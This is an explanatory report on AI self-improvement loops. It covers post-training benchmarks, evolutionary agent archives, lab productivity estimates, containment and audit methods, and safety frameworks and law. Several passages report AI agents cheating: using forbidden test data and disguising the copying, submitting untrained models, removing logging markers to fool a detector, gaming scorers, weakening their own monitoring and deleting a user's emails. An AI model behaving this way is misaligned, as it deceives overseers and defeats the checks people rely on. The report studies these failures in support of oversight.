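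Of the 263 agent submissions that Chi and colleagues could classify, 141 changed only settings such as run length or learning rate. The other 122 changed the learning procedure or its data and scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the first group. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the share of submissions with such changes from 8% to 64%. Stronger models also attempted these changes more often, so the difference in scores does not show how much the changes themselves helped.

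*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a broader job, post-training, which is the further training companies use to turn a newly trained language model into a useful assistant. Before post-training, a model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. In the benchmark, an agent gets one of four small models and has ten hours on an Nvidia H100 chip to improve the model's performance on one of seven tests. It receives no data or starting code, so it has to find or write its own.

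| Model tested | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original models, without examples in the prompt | 7.5% |
| Original models, with examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| After post-training by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
| After post-training by Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% |
| After post-training by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Official versions, post-trained by their developers | 51.1% |

The three Claude models came out within about six months, so progress was fast. But a few examples in the prompt, without any training, raised the score to 18.1%. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes the score as a measure of broad post-training competence, but the average depends heavily on two tests. Over a third of Opus 4.6's gain comes from a test of calling software functions, where the score rose from 1.5% to 75.9%. Another quarter comes from a multiple-choice science test, where it rose from 8.5% to 25.5%,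 about what random guessing would achieve.

Agents sometimes beat the official versions on a single test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version. Google's version was also meant to hold conversations, answer questions and write, while the agent could sacrifice the model's other abilities to raise one score.

The agents also broke the rules. A language model that audited the runs flagged Opus 4.6, the top scorer, for using forbidden test material in 12 of 84 runs. In one case, Opus 4.6 added suffixes to the names of functions copied from the test, which made the copying harder to spot. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, failed to train its model and submitted the official version instead. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models, but did so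 hours later, probably because the rule had dropped out of its context window.

By November 2026, the scores were higher. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports 27.80 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 29.95 for an agent trained with RSI-Dojo, which produces post-training tasks for agents to practise on and uses the records of their work as training data. This comes closer to recursion than AlphaEvolve's 1%, because the training makes a model better at training other models. But those other models are small, and the trained agent did not produce its own successor. Rank and colleagues had predicted that agents would reach about 30% fairly easily, by teaching the models to follow instructions and give answers in the right format. They expected progress towards 50% to be much harder. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, so the best current score may be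 higher.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. It tests agents on code that people have already improved many times. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each further 1% speed-up, though it considers this estimate very uncertain. METR then let six AI models continue from a record set in March 2026, with budgets of up to $10,000, enough to pay people for a speed-up of roughly 4%. The models made only small contributions.

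### What the laboratories measure

Benchmarks like these score an agent on a complete task. In a company, people can choose which work to give AI and can correct its mistakes, so AI may speed up research well before it can do the whole job.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated how often the company's agents finish the work that its researchers give them. In October, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The overall figure depends on which tasks researchers choose to give the agents. It could rise because researchers have learned what agents are good at, or understate the agents' progress because researchers have started giving them harder work.

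Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in mid-August, while people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that available computing power had also grown, which makes it hard to tell how much the agents contributed. It adds that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

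METR's November 2026 estimate, which prompted Salvaggio's essay, concerns the speed of research at Anthropic as a whole and how much of its acceleration is due to AI. An earlier calculation by METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) shows how hard this is to establish. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output need not have grown eightfold. If it grew with the cube root of code output, for example, it would have doubled. Kwa tried several economic models, and in all of them a researcher's output more than doubled. Kwa assumed that a line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

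Researchers give higher figures when asked directly. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain at a median of 2 times with Claude Opus 4.6 and an average of 4 times with Claude Mythos. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated the true increase at about 1.6 times. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) found that such reports run high partly because people use AI for extra jobs that it does quickly but that they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey was too small and too loosely worded to be good evidence about the level of risk.

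Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

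The two statements are hard to reconcile if both concern the same models. Both can be true if AI does a growing share of the work while research problems get harder. In that case, AI's large contribution would keep the index rising steadily when progress would otherwise have slowed. Google has not published a comparison that would separate these effects.

*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), measures a narrower skill, choosing experiments. On eight open-ended research tasks, a model or a human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 experts on each task. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

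| Evidence | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November | Delegated two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finish alone | 46%, up from 23% in March |
| METR, November | AI's part in the acceleration of Anthropic's research | AI assistance sped up research |
| Kwa, July | Research output per person, inferred from code | More than doubled |
| Google DeepMind, October | Trend in the capability of its models | No significant speed-up |
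| *TasteVal*, October | Efficient use of compute in choosing experiments | 2.3 times the best expert |

Most of this work does not use an evolutionary archive. Researchers give tasks to general-purpose agents, examine the results and decide what to try next. The laboratories' figures are therefore evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but not that archives of self-editing agents do. If models improve faster, such archives may also become less important, since a new model can improve an agent more than months of scaffold changes.

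### How the loop could lead to catastrophe

The argument that such loops pose a catastrophic risk has five steps:

1. AI agents take over most of the work of training their successors.
2. Better models speed up that work, so each round takes less time.
3. People can no longer review one round properly before the next begins.
4. A flawed goal or a dangerous skill gets into a model and passes to later ones before anyone notices.
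5. One of these models has enough ability and access to do catastrophic harm, either on its own or in the hands of someone who misuses it.

AI systems have begun to help train AI models. AlphaEvolve has made Gemini's training slightly cheaper, and OpenAI's agents monitor training runs. But people still choose the direction of research, and agents working alone are much worse at post-training than the companies' own teams.

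There is much less evidence that rounds are getting shorter. AlphaEvolve's feedback took months, and none of the laboratories' figures compares the length of successive rounds. Whether rounds will shorten depends largely on the returns to research and on how much of the work has to wait for experiments.

People could fall behind on review even if rounds stay the same length, because agents can fit more changes into each round. If people at Anthropic merge eight times as much code and spend the same total time reviewing it, each line gets an eighth as much review time. AI reviewers could make up for some of the lost time if people can rely on their judgement.

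The evidence for hidden flaws comes from separate experiments, none of which followed a flaw through several generations of leading models. In *PostTrainBench*, agents put forbidden material into training data and sometimes disguised it, and a flaw could enter a model the same way. Shao and colleagues found that models became less safe when they trained on tasks they had generated themselves. A flaw in a model's weights is also harder to find than one in a scaffold. Anyone who reads agent 114's code can see that it no longer writes the markers, and can put them back, but a flaw in the weights may show up only in certain situations. A later model can also acquire the flaw by training on text that the earlier one wrote.

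The last step is a prediction about what future models will be able to do and what they will have access to. It also depends on people, who can stop a training run or decide not to release a model.

Small disagreements about each step lead to large ones about the whole argument. If each step has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 33%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 3%. But multiplying the chances can mislead, because not every step is necessary. For example, a dangerous skill could spread even if rounds got no shorter, if nobody tested for it.

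### How soon, and why some doubt it

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects the early steps soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors consider it likely that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

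Todd's essay, from earlier in 2026, applies the objection about compute for experiments to these productivity figures. If progress grows only with the square root of labour, a 1.6-fold increase in labour productivity speeds it up by 26%. The AI Futures Project's estimate of the productivity gain was then also close to 1.6.

*TasteVal* weakens this objection, because a model that chooses experiments better gets more out of the same compute. If its result held for AI research in general, switching from the best experts to Opus 5.5 would be worth as much as 2.3 times the compute. But the tasks were far smaller than the development of a leading model, and Google DeepMind's steady trend suggests that such gains have not yet shown up in its pace of progress.

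According to OpenAI's figures, the odds that an agent would finish a two-to-four-hour task alone rose by a factor of 2.9 between March and October. By a rough projection from that rate, agents would complete about 87% of such tasks by the end of 2027. That would transform a laboratory's daily work, but the best researchers also decide which problems are worth months of effort, and success on tasks that take a few hours does not measure that ability. For the forecast to come true, agents would have to master this longer-term work just as quickly, or their help with research would have to speed up the trend.

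## Containing and auditing an open-ended loop

The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run produced 80 agents in about two weeks, about one every four hours. A person who spent half an hour on each code change could have reviewed them all in a 40-hour week. Reading the logs of the agents' behaviour would have taken about ten weeks, if 41 of them attempted 60 tasks each and each of the roughly 2,500 logs took ten minutes to read. Even a slow loop produces more logs than its operators can read, so they have to limit what the agents can do and choose carefully what to check.

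### Safeguards in the published systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine, DGM-H and the Mendel Gödel Machine all run agent-written code in containers, which are isolated software environments with their own files. Liu and colleagues also made the host computer's files read-only. If an agent deletes the wrong folder or starts a faulty program, the damage should stay in the container. But a container does not protect the code and logs inside it. Agent 114 fooled the detector for invented tool calls without leaving its container.

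Isolating an agent during the search doesn't make it safe to use afterwards. Liu and colleagues ran no dedicated safety audit of their evolved agents, and they call for a new review before anyone gives such agents access to production systems, outside services or storage beyond the container, where an unintended change could spread in ways that are hard to trace or undo.

Network restrictions are meant to keep agents from sending data out, tampering with other computers or looking up answers. Looking up answers is a real risk with SWE-bench, because its tasks come from public projects whose fixes are online. Agents in the Mendel system have no network access. Those in DGM-H cannot browse the internet but can install common software packages from a mirror, a copy of the public collections. Neither restriction stops a model from using answers it learned in training, and Zhang and colleagues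 think SWE-bench was probably in the models' training data.

The isolation also has to work. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that a misconfigured environment had let its models reach real outside systems during tests. Before each run, operators can lower this risk by checking from inside the container that outside connections fail.

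Limits on time, memory and spending stop runaway programs and prevent excessive bills. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a self-improving research agent with a spending limit for each run, $4 by default, which the system checks before every call to the model. Such limits don't restrict what an agent does within them, and a harmful command may take only a second. They also apply to one run at a time, so the total still depends on the number of rounds, which the agents in DGM-H cannot change.

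Hidden test tasks address a different failure, in which an agent adapts too closely to the tasks it practised on. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that hidden tasks prevent direct leaks of the final test but don't stop an agent from gaming the score that guides the search.

DGM-H also logs every prompt, tool call, output, code change, failure and test result, and the researchers published these logs. Sakana AI says the Darwin Gödel Machine's record of changes let people catch agent 114's trick quickly. But a log helps only if someone reads it, and it is reliable only if the agent cannot alter it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, recommend keeping logs and grading scripts in read-only storage outside the sandbox. The Infinity Machine records tool calls with code that the agent cannot edit. The concern extends beyond small research systems. ABC News reported in October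 2026 that OpenAI said some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

Human supervision is the vaguest of these safeguards. Sakana AI says all self-modification took place under human supervision, but nobody had to approve a change. The system evaluated each change automatically while people monitored the scores and the code. Reviewers may therefore find a problem only after the flawed agent has been added to the archive and been used to produce new ones.

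The Infinity Machine instead tests a proposed edit to its own scaffold before adopting it. The edit may change at most 12 files, lower the score by at most 0.03 on either of two task sets, and raise the cost to at most 1.5 times that of the current version. If the score rises by more than 0.3, a person must review the edit. This last rule would catch only crude tricks. It would miss the 15-point flaw in the earlier example, and it would delay a harmless repair to the answer format, like the one that raised the score of DGM-H's paper reviewers from zero to about one half. Ganesan reports only one attempt to get a self-written set of working advice through these checks, and they rejected it because of its cost, so there is little evidence yet about how well they separate good edits from bad ones.

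### What agents may edit

Most of these safeguards work only if the agents cannot edit them. Ganesan's rule is that agents may edit anything they might have a legitimate reason to change, except what would let them change their own grade. Other designers set different limits.

| Component | Darwin Gödel Machine | DGM-H | Red Queen Gödel Machine | Infinity Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Editable | Editable | Editable | Editable after checks |
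| Improvement procedure | Diagnosis fixed | Editable | Editable | Editable after checks |
| Parent selection | Fixed | Fixed, except in one experiment | Fixed | Fixed |
| Evaluator | Fixed | Fixed | Replaceable between periods | Fixed, but an agent may write it beforehand |

None of the four lets agents change the execution environment or the model's weights.

An agent that can edit its own scaffold can remove any safeguard written into it, such as a prompt that forbids something, a tool that refuses certain commands or the code that keeps a log. *Ouroboros* (2026), which describes a coding agent that edits its own core, therefore treats prompts, tests, tools, review rules and recovery procedures as relevant to security.

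A rule in a prompt can disappear even without an edit. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) cites an agent built with OpenClaw, a popular agent program, whose user had told it to ask before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software shortened the conversation and lost that instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's emails. The best Darwin Gödel Machine agent also summarises long conversations, so it could lose an instruction the same way. A rule that must always hold belongs in the container's permissions, where edits and summaries can't remove it.

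If the meta agent is editable, people lose control over what the system tries to improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a fixed diagnosis prompt, where its operators could add a ban on changing the logging code. In DGM-H, a later meta agent could delete that ban. A flawed meta agent also makes flaws in the task agent harder to remove, because it may reintroduce them after someone has fixed them.

Parent selection determines which lineages grow. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed rule, every archived agent keeps some chance of becoming a parent, and operators can exclude a suspect branch. A rule written by the agents could bring that branch back or stop selecting from all the others. DGM-H's experiment with self-written rules showed no clear gain to offset this loss of control.

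If agents could freely edit the evaluator, a higher score would no longer be evidence of improvement, because the simplest way to raise it would be to make the test easier. The Red Queen system limits this danger by testing each replacement on trusted examples. But a fixed evaluator can also be wrong. Agents in the Infinity Machine gamed lenient scorers four times, usually within a single round. In a separate run, an agent wrote the scoring program before the search began, and the program gave higher scores to worse results. The system had tested the program on cases with known answers and had another agent look for weaknesses, but none of the checks caught the error.

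Every other safeguard depends on the execution environment. An agent that could change its container's settings could give itself network access, more time or permission to rewrite the logs. *Ouroboros* keeps the power to halt, replace or roll back the system outside the agent. Its emergency command stops all running processes before the agent handles the message. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a similar arrangement, in which an unmodifiable part of the system could evaluate and halt the rest.

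If the weights were editable, reviewers could no longer read what had changed. They can see a scaffold edit as added and deleted lines, but a round of training can alter billions of numbers at once, so they would have to infer its effects from tests. Freezing the weights is not enough if the scaffold can choose which model to call. *Ouroboros* warns that an agent could find a more capable or less constrained model through an ordinary settings change.

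*Hyperagents* gives safety as one reason for keeping the outer components fixed, but it also proposes making them modifiable in future, first the search loop and the evaluation, then the execution environment and eventually the hardware. The aim is to improve performance, because the researchers suspect that the fixed tasks and evaluation caused DGM-H's plateau.

If they are right, people could still get some of the benefit by changing the fixed parts themselves between runs. Ganesan wrote new sets of search strategies by hand three times, and says such manual changes played a decisive part in several of the Infinity Machine's results. This is slower than letting the agents do it, but a person remains responsible for the rules. The Red Queen system shows that the case for an editable evaluator can at least be tested. *Hyperagents* includes no experiment suggesting that an editable execution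 environment would bring a gain worth the loss of containment.

### Tracing a flaw through the family tree

Each child starts as a copy of its parent, so a flaw passes to all of an agent's descendants unless a later edit removes it. A flaw introduced in an agent with 40 descendants can therefore end up in 41 agents. Reviewers should start with the agents that have the most descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, agent 24 would have been near the top of the list, because a large group of later agents inherited its text-replacement command.

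An edit to logging, permissions or tests deserves a review even if the agent has no children, and agent 114's edit would have qualified. A new agent with a high score also needs an early review because the search is likely to pick it as a parent soon. For example, a loop could require a person's approval before any agent has its third child. Most agents would never need that approval, and the search could continue with others while one waits for it.

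The family tree also makes it easier to check an agent before release. The best SWE-bench agent's code consists of the base agent and six successive changes, so a reviewer can ignore the edits on other branches. Reviewers also have to test the finished agent, because two edits that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, if one edit saves the output of every command and another copies saved text into public reports, the agent may publish a password.

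If operators find a serious flaw in an agent, they need to be able to remove its whole branch from selection. In the Darwin Gödel Machine or DGM-H, they could do this by setting the selection weight of the agent and all its descendants to zero, while keeping the code for study. In DGM-H they would also have to exclude those agents from the midpoint calculation, or their scores would still influence which other agents become parents.

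Removing a branch also removes the best tools if they are in it. Operators could instead repair the flawed ancestor and reapply the good later edits, but they would have to retest every repaired agent. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, so retesting 40 descendants at that price would cost $14,000.

Flaws can also spread without being inherited. The Mendel Gödel Machine adapts ideas from one lineage to another, and DGM-H's meta agents can read the whole archive. A flaw might therefore reach an agent whose ancestors never had it, and removing the original branch would leave the copy in place. To trace such cases, the logs must list the editing agent's parent and any other agents whose code and records it read.

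Records matter even more when an agent edits itself during everyday use. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. Its behaviour drifted for two weeks before anyone noticed. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes storing each self-modification in the same log as the agent's other actions. People could then replay a run from before the change and see where its behaviour began to differ. The design has not yet been tested on a self-improving agent. Even a perfect rollback would restore only the agent and could not retrieve data it had already sent elsewhere.

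When safety rules become stricter, an archive can also bring back behaviour that the operators have since banned, because its older agents passed earlier tests and any of them may become a parent again. Retesting the entire archive after every rule change would take a lot of work. It takes less to retest an old agent only when the search is about to use it, much as the Red Queen system re-scores agents after replacing its evaluator.

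### How much a random sample can find

An archive with thousands of agents is too large for people to review in full, so they might check a random sample. If a share f of the variants carries a flaw and reviewers check n of them, then

chance of finding at least one flawed variant = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share with the flaw | 50 reviews | 300 reviews | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
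| 10% | 99.5% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 39.5% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 2,995 |

Fifty reviews will therefore probably miss a flaw that affects one variant in a hundred. The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise the flaw whenever they see it. If they notice it only half the time, 300 reviews have a 78% chance of finding it, instead of 95%. A tired reviewer could miss an edit that looks as innocent as Agent 114's.

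Finding one flawed variant is also much easier than finding all of them. If 100 out of 10,000 variants have the flaw, a random sample of 300 will contain three on average. Auditors can trace one of these back through the archive and find the rest if all 100 inherited the flaw from a common ancestor, but not if it arose separately in each.

If reviewers find no sign of a flaw in a sample of 300 variants, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of all variants have it, but in an archive of 10,000 that could still be almost 100. Those variants also matter out of proportion to their number if the flaw raises their scores.

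Sheth and colleagues suggest layered oversight, in which lightweight monitors screen everything and pass suspicious cases to more careful reviewers. Suppose an automatic monitor flags 500 of the 10,000 variants, including 80 of the 100 flawed ones. A random sample of 500 would contain only about five flawed variants. But a better monitor leaves fewer flawed variants among those it clears, so finding one takes more reviews. In this example, reviewers would need to check about 1,300 of the other 9,500 variants to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 20 that the monitor missed.

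### Can people control the search without stifling it?

Researchers disagreed about controlling open-ended systems well before these coding agents existed. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue that control is difficult because the designer's influence is indirect. Someone running an open-ended search sets up incentives and conditions rather than specifying a product, then sees what develops, much like the regulator of an economy. Clune later helped develop both the Darwin Gödel Machine and DGM-H.

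Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what the designer wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. Biological evolution rewards survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who use birth control and care about justice. They argue that almost everything of moral worth in human life depends on this gap, although a designer who wanted agents to pursue exactly what the search rewards would call it a failure. They add that designers may even want agents to outgrow the incentives that shaped them. The analogy is less reassuring than it seems. People approve of where evolution led partly because they judge it by values that evolution helped form, and an agent's designer has no assurance of liking the values the agent ends up with.

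The biological evidence on control is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia to control a pest failed to do so and caused great ecological damage. One difference is that the breeders could examine each generation and choose which foxes to breed, while nobody could recall the toads. By this comparison, a contained archive with regular reviews is more like the fox farm, and an agent that edits itself on thousands of users' computers is more like the toads.

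Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations but propose several experiments. In one, researchers would run a search partway, then continue it several times from the same point with different random choices. If the results were similar, people could predict roughly where such a search leads. An archive makes this experiment easy to set up because it preserves the starting point, though each continuation costs money. There is already a hint of predictability in DGM-H, where agents that could rewrite the parent-selection rule arrived at versions of the same formula in every run. If they did so because of how the underlying model was trained, searches built on one model could also share its mistakes.

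Sheth and colleagues take a firmer view of the risks. They adopt a definition in which a system is open-ended if an observer who stops learning will always face later outputs that are harder to predict, while an observer who keeps watching will get better at predicting them. Because later outputs can always become harder to predict, they argue, a safety check made today cannot guarantee that those outputs will be safe. They also describe an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must make the third worse.

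The argument against one-time checks is convincing, since each new agent is a program that the check never covered. But an unpredictable program can still be easy to contain. Without network access, it has few ways to do harm outside its container. The second condition in the definition also means that people who keep reviewing the system can learn how it tends to behave.

The triangle is less convincing as a general law. Sheth and colleagues illustrate it with OpenClaw's rapid growth and accompanying security holes, but do not prove it. It may hold for a system that is already as fast, inventive and safe as its design allows, but most systems have room to improve. Shah and Kathrotia describe a system that gradually reduces how much each edit may change and removes unused code. Both measures make the code easier to review and also helped the agents on unfamiliar tasks. In Shah and Kathrotia's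 own experiments on SWE-bench Lite, changing one module at a time and checking each update worked better than rewriting the whole scaffold, and used far less computation.

Sheth and colleagues do not want to restrict research on open-ended systems broadly, and they say a system making art or games can have more freedom than one controlling robots. This is their answer to sceptics who might argue that safety rules will either fail or take away the freedom that makes these systems useful. It is milder than their opening position, which calls for addressing the risks before further development.

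In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) propose building AI that is good at doing research with people, and reject the goal of a loop that runs without them. The AI would be trained and tested for collaboration on tasks from choosing problems to analysing errors, as developers now train and test AI for coding. They argue that this would be faster than autonomous self-improvement, because people and AI currently have different strengths, and safer, because people could steer at each step. Foerster also worked on *Hyperagents*, whose loop has no step where a person approves an edit.

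Weston and Foerster support the claim about speed with examples from the history of AI, not with an experiment. The Infinity Machine provides a little evidence for the claim. It produced four results that beat the published state of the art in quantum information when a person chose the problems, wrote the tests and updated the notes between sessions, but it only matched existing records in three fully autonomous runs. The comparison is weak because the problems were different and the autonomous runs cost less than $10 each. Weco's eight-day automated search is evidence against the claim, since it clearly beat the company's own human-tuned agent on contest optimisation problems.

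They acknowledge a limit to their safety argument. They expect successful collaboration to lead eventually to a superintelligent system that can improve itself. People would have had more chances to shape that system, but would still have to decide how much to let it do alone.

Human review also slows the loop by a larger factor when the automated part is faster. A half-hour review would have added about 12% to each four-hour round of the Darwin Gödel Machine. If the automated part took only ten minutes, the same review would take up three quarters of the round, and skipping it would make the loop four times as fast.

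## Who decides whether a loop may continue

At present, whoever runs the loop decides whether to skip that review. The closest thing to a general rule is a safety framework, a policy in which an AI developer sets out which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when its models acquire them. Three such frameworks cover AI that automates AI research: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025); and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, September 2025).

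### What the companies have promised

| Framework | Threshold for automated AI research | What the company says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its researchers at up to five times the cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress and the pace looks set to rise further | Carry out plans for security, monitoring and alignment, and report on them |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Put safeguards in place before release |
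| OpenAI, Critical | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a new model generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until it has defined adequate safeguards, and apply them during development |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Protect the model from theft, and review the risks before release or large-scale internal use |
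| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same, with stronger security |

Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, the total gain is ninefold, and a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity would speed up progress by much less. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, so the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour. Cotra estimates that AI would have to multiply researchers' labour by a factor of four to nine to double overall progress. AI will therefore probably reach OpenAI's High threshold well before Anthropic's.

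Anthropic revised its threshold in July to exclude progress that is constant or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. The company is trying to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and admits that this has been hard to measure. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unpublished version of the risk report, but that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold. No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential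 RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's estimate for the year to October was also about 2, with an interval from 1.3 to 3.

On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its stock-market launch, the company declared the threshold met. Zinner points out that it based this declaration on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Relying on expectations makes the decision harder for outsiders to check, but waiting for proof also has a drawback. In the example above, six months of progress bring a threefold gain at the normal pace and a ninefold gain at the doubled pace, so a company that notices the change six months late faces models three times as advanced as it had planned for.

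The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy included a commitment to pause. Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026, arguing that if only careful developers pause, the least careful ones set the pace. It now commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead in models that cross the threshold, or if all its competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. In other cases it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

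Anthropic has held models back from the public. In August, it had no plan to release its strongest internal model but was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. A pause in releases does not in itself stop a company from using the unreleased models to build the next ones.

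EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol as below that level. OpenAI has not yet had to apply its Critical rule for self-improvement, but its handling of cybersecurity suggests what might happen. In *Path to Astra*, from September, OpenAI gave a model its first Critical rating, for finding and exploiting security flaws, and described the stronger safeguards it would add for release. GPT-6.2 Astra also went on sale with a Critical cybersecurity rating. Reaching the Critical level led to more safeguards rather than a lasting halt. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework never defines which safeguards would be sufficient at that level, which leaves the company free to decide when it may resume.

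In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, which suggests that it does not think it has reached even its lower threshold.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the state summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. SB 53 sets no threshold for automated AI research and does not require an official to approve training runs.

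The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, providers of the most capable models must assess the risk of loss of control, and should consider whether a model can automate AI research. They must assess risks during development as well as at release. However, the Act mainly concerns models that a company puts on the European market, and a company may never put a model it keeps for internal research on that market.

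OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit both sets of rules. It has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but none specifically for self-improvement, which OpenAI tracks separately in its voluntary framework.

### Three loops under these rules

The first case is a university that runs an archive loop through a commercial interface. The Darwin Gödel Machine was close to this case, since a university laboratory helped to develop it and its agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The model's provider could cut off access, but it would first have to notice the loop, and requests to edit Python files look like ordinary programming. The provider's safety framework is little help, because the company rates a model before release, using the scaffolds it has at the time, and so cannot test the ones the loop writes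 later.

The university has no duties under SB 53 because it has not trained a frontier model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies another company's model generally becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and editing a scaffold uses none. The researchers therefore decide when to stop, within the model provider's terms of use and any rules of their own institution. A run like the Darwin Gödel Machine's costs about $22,000, so money is not much of an obstacle either.

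A company using open weights has even more freedom. Liu and colleagues ran the Mendel Gödel Machine on an open Qwen model, and anyone with suitable chips can do the same. The model's developer cannot see the loop or switch it off. If the company also trains the model, the one-third rule would let it use over 3 × 10²⁴ operations on a model that took 10²⁵ to train before it counted as a provider. The company would be liable under ordinary law for damage the loop caused, but nobody would have checked the loop beforehand.

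The frameworks deal most fully with a laboratory that connects a loop to its training code. Anthropic's risk reports must cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the company decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days from that decision to publish an analysis, and the loop may run in the meantime. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace of one agent every four hours, a loop would produce 180 agents in 30 days, though rounds that include training would probably take longer.

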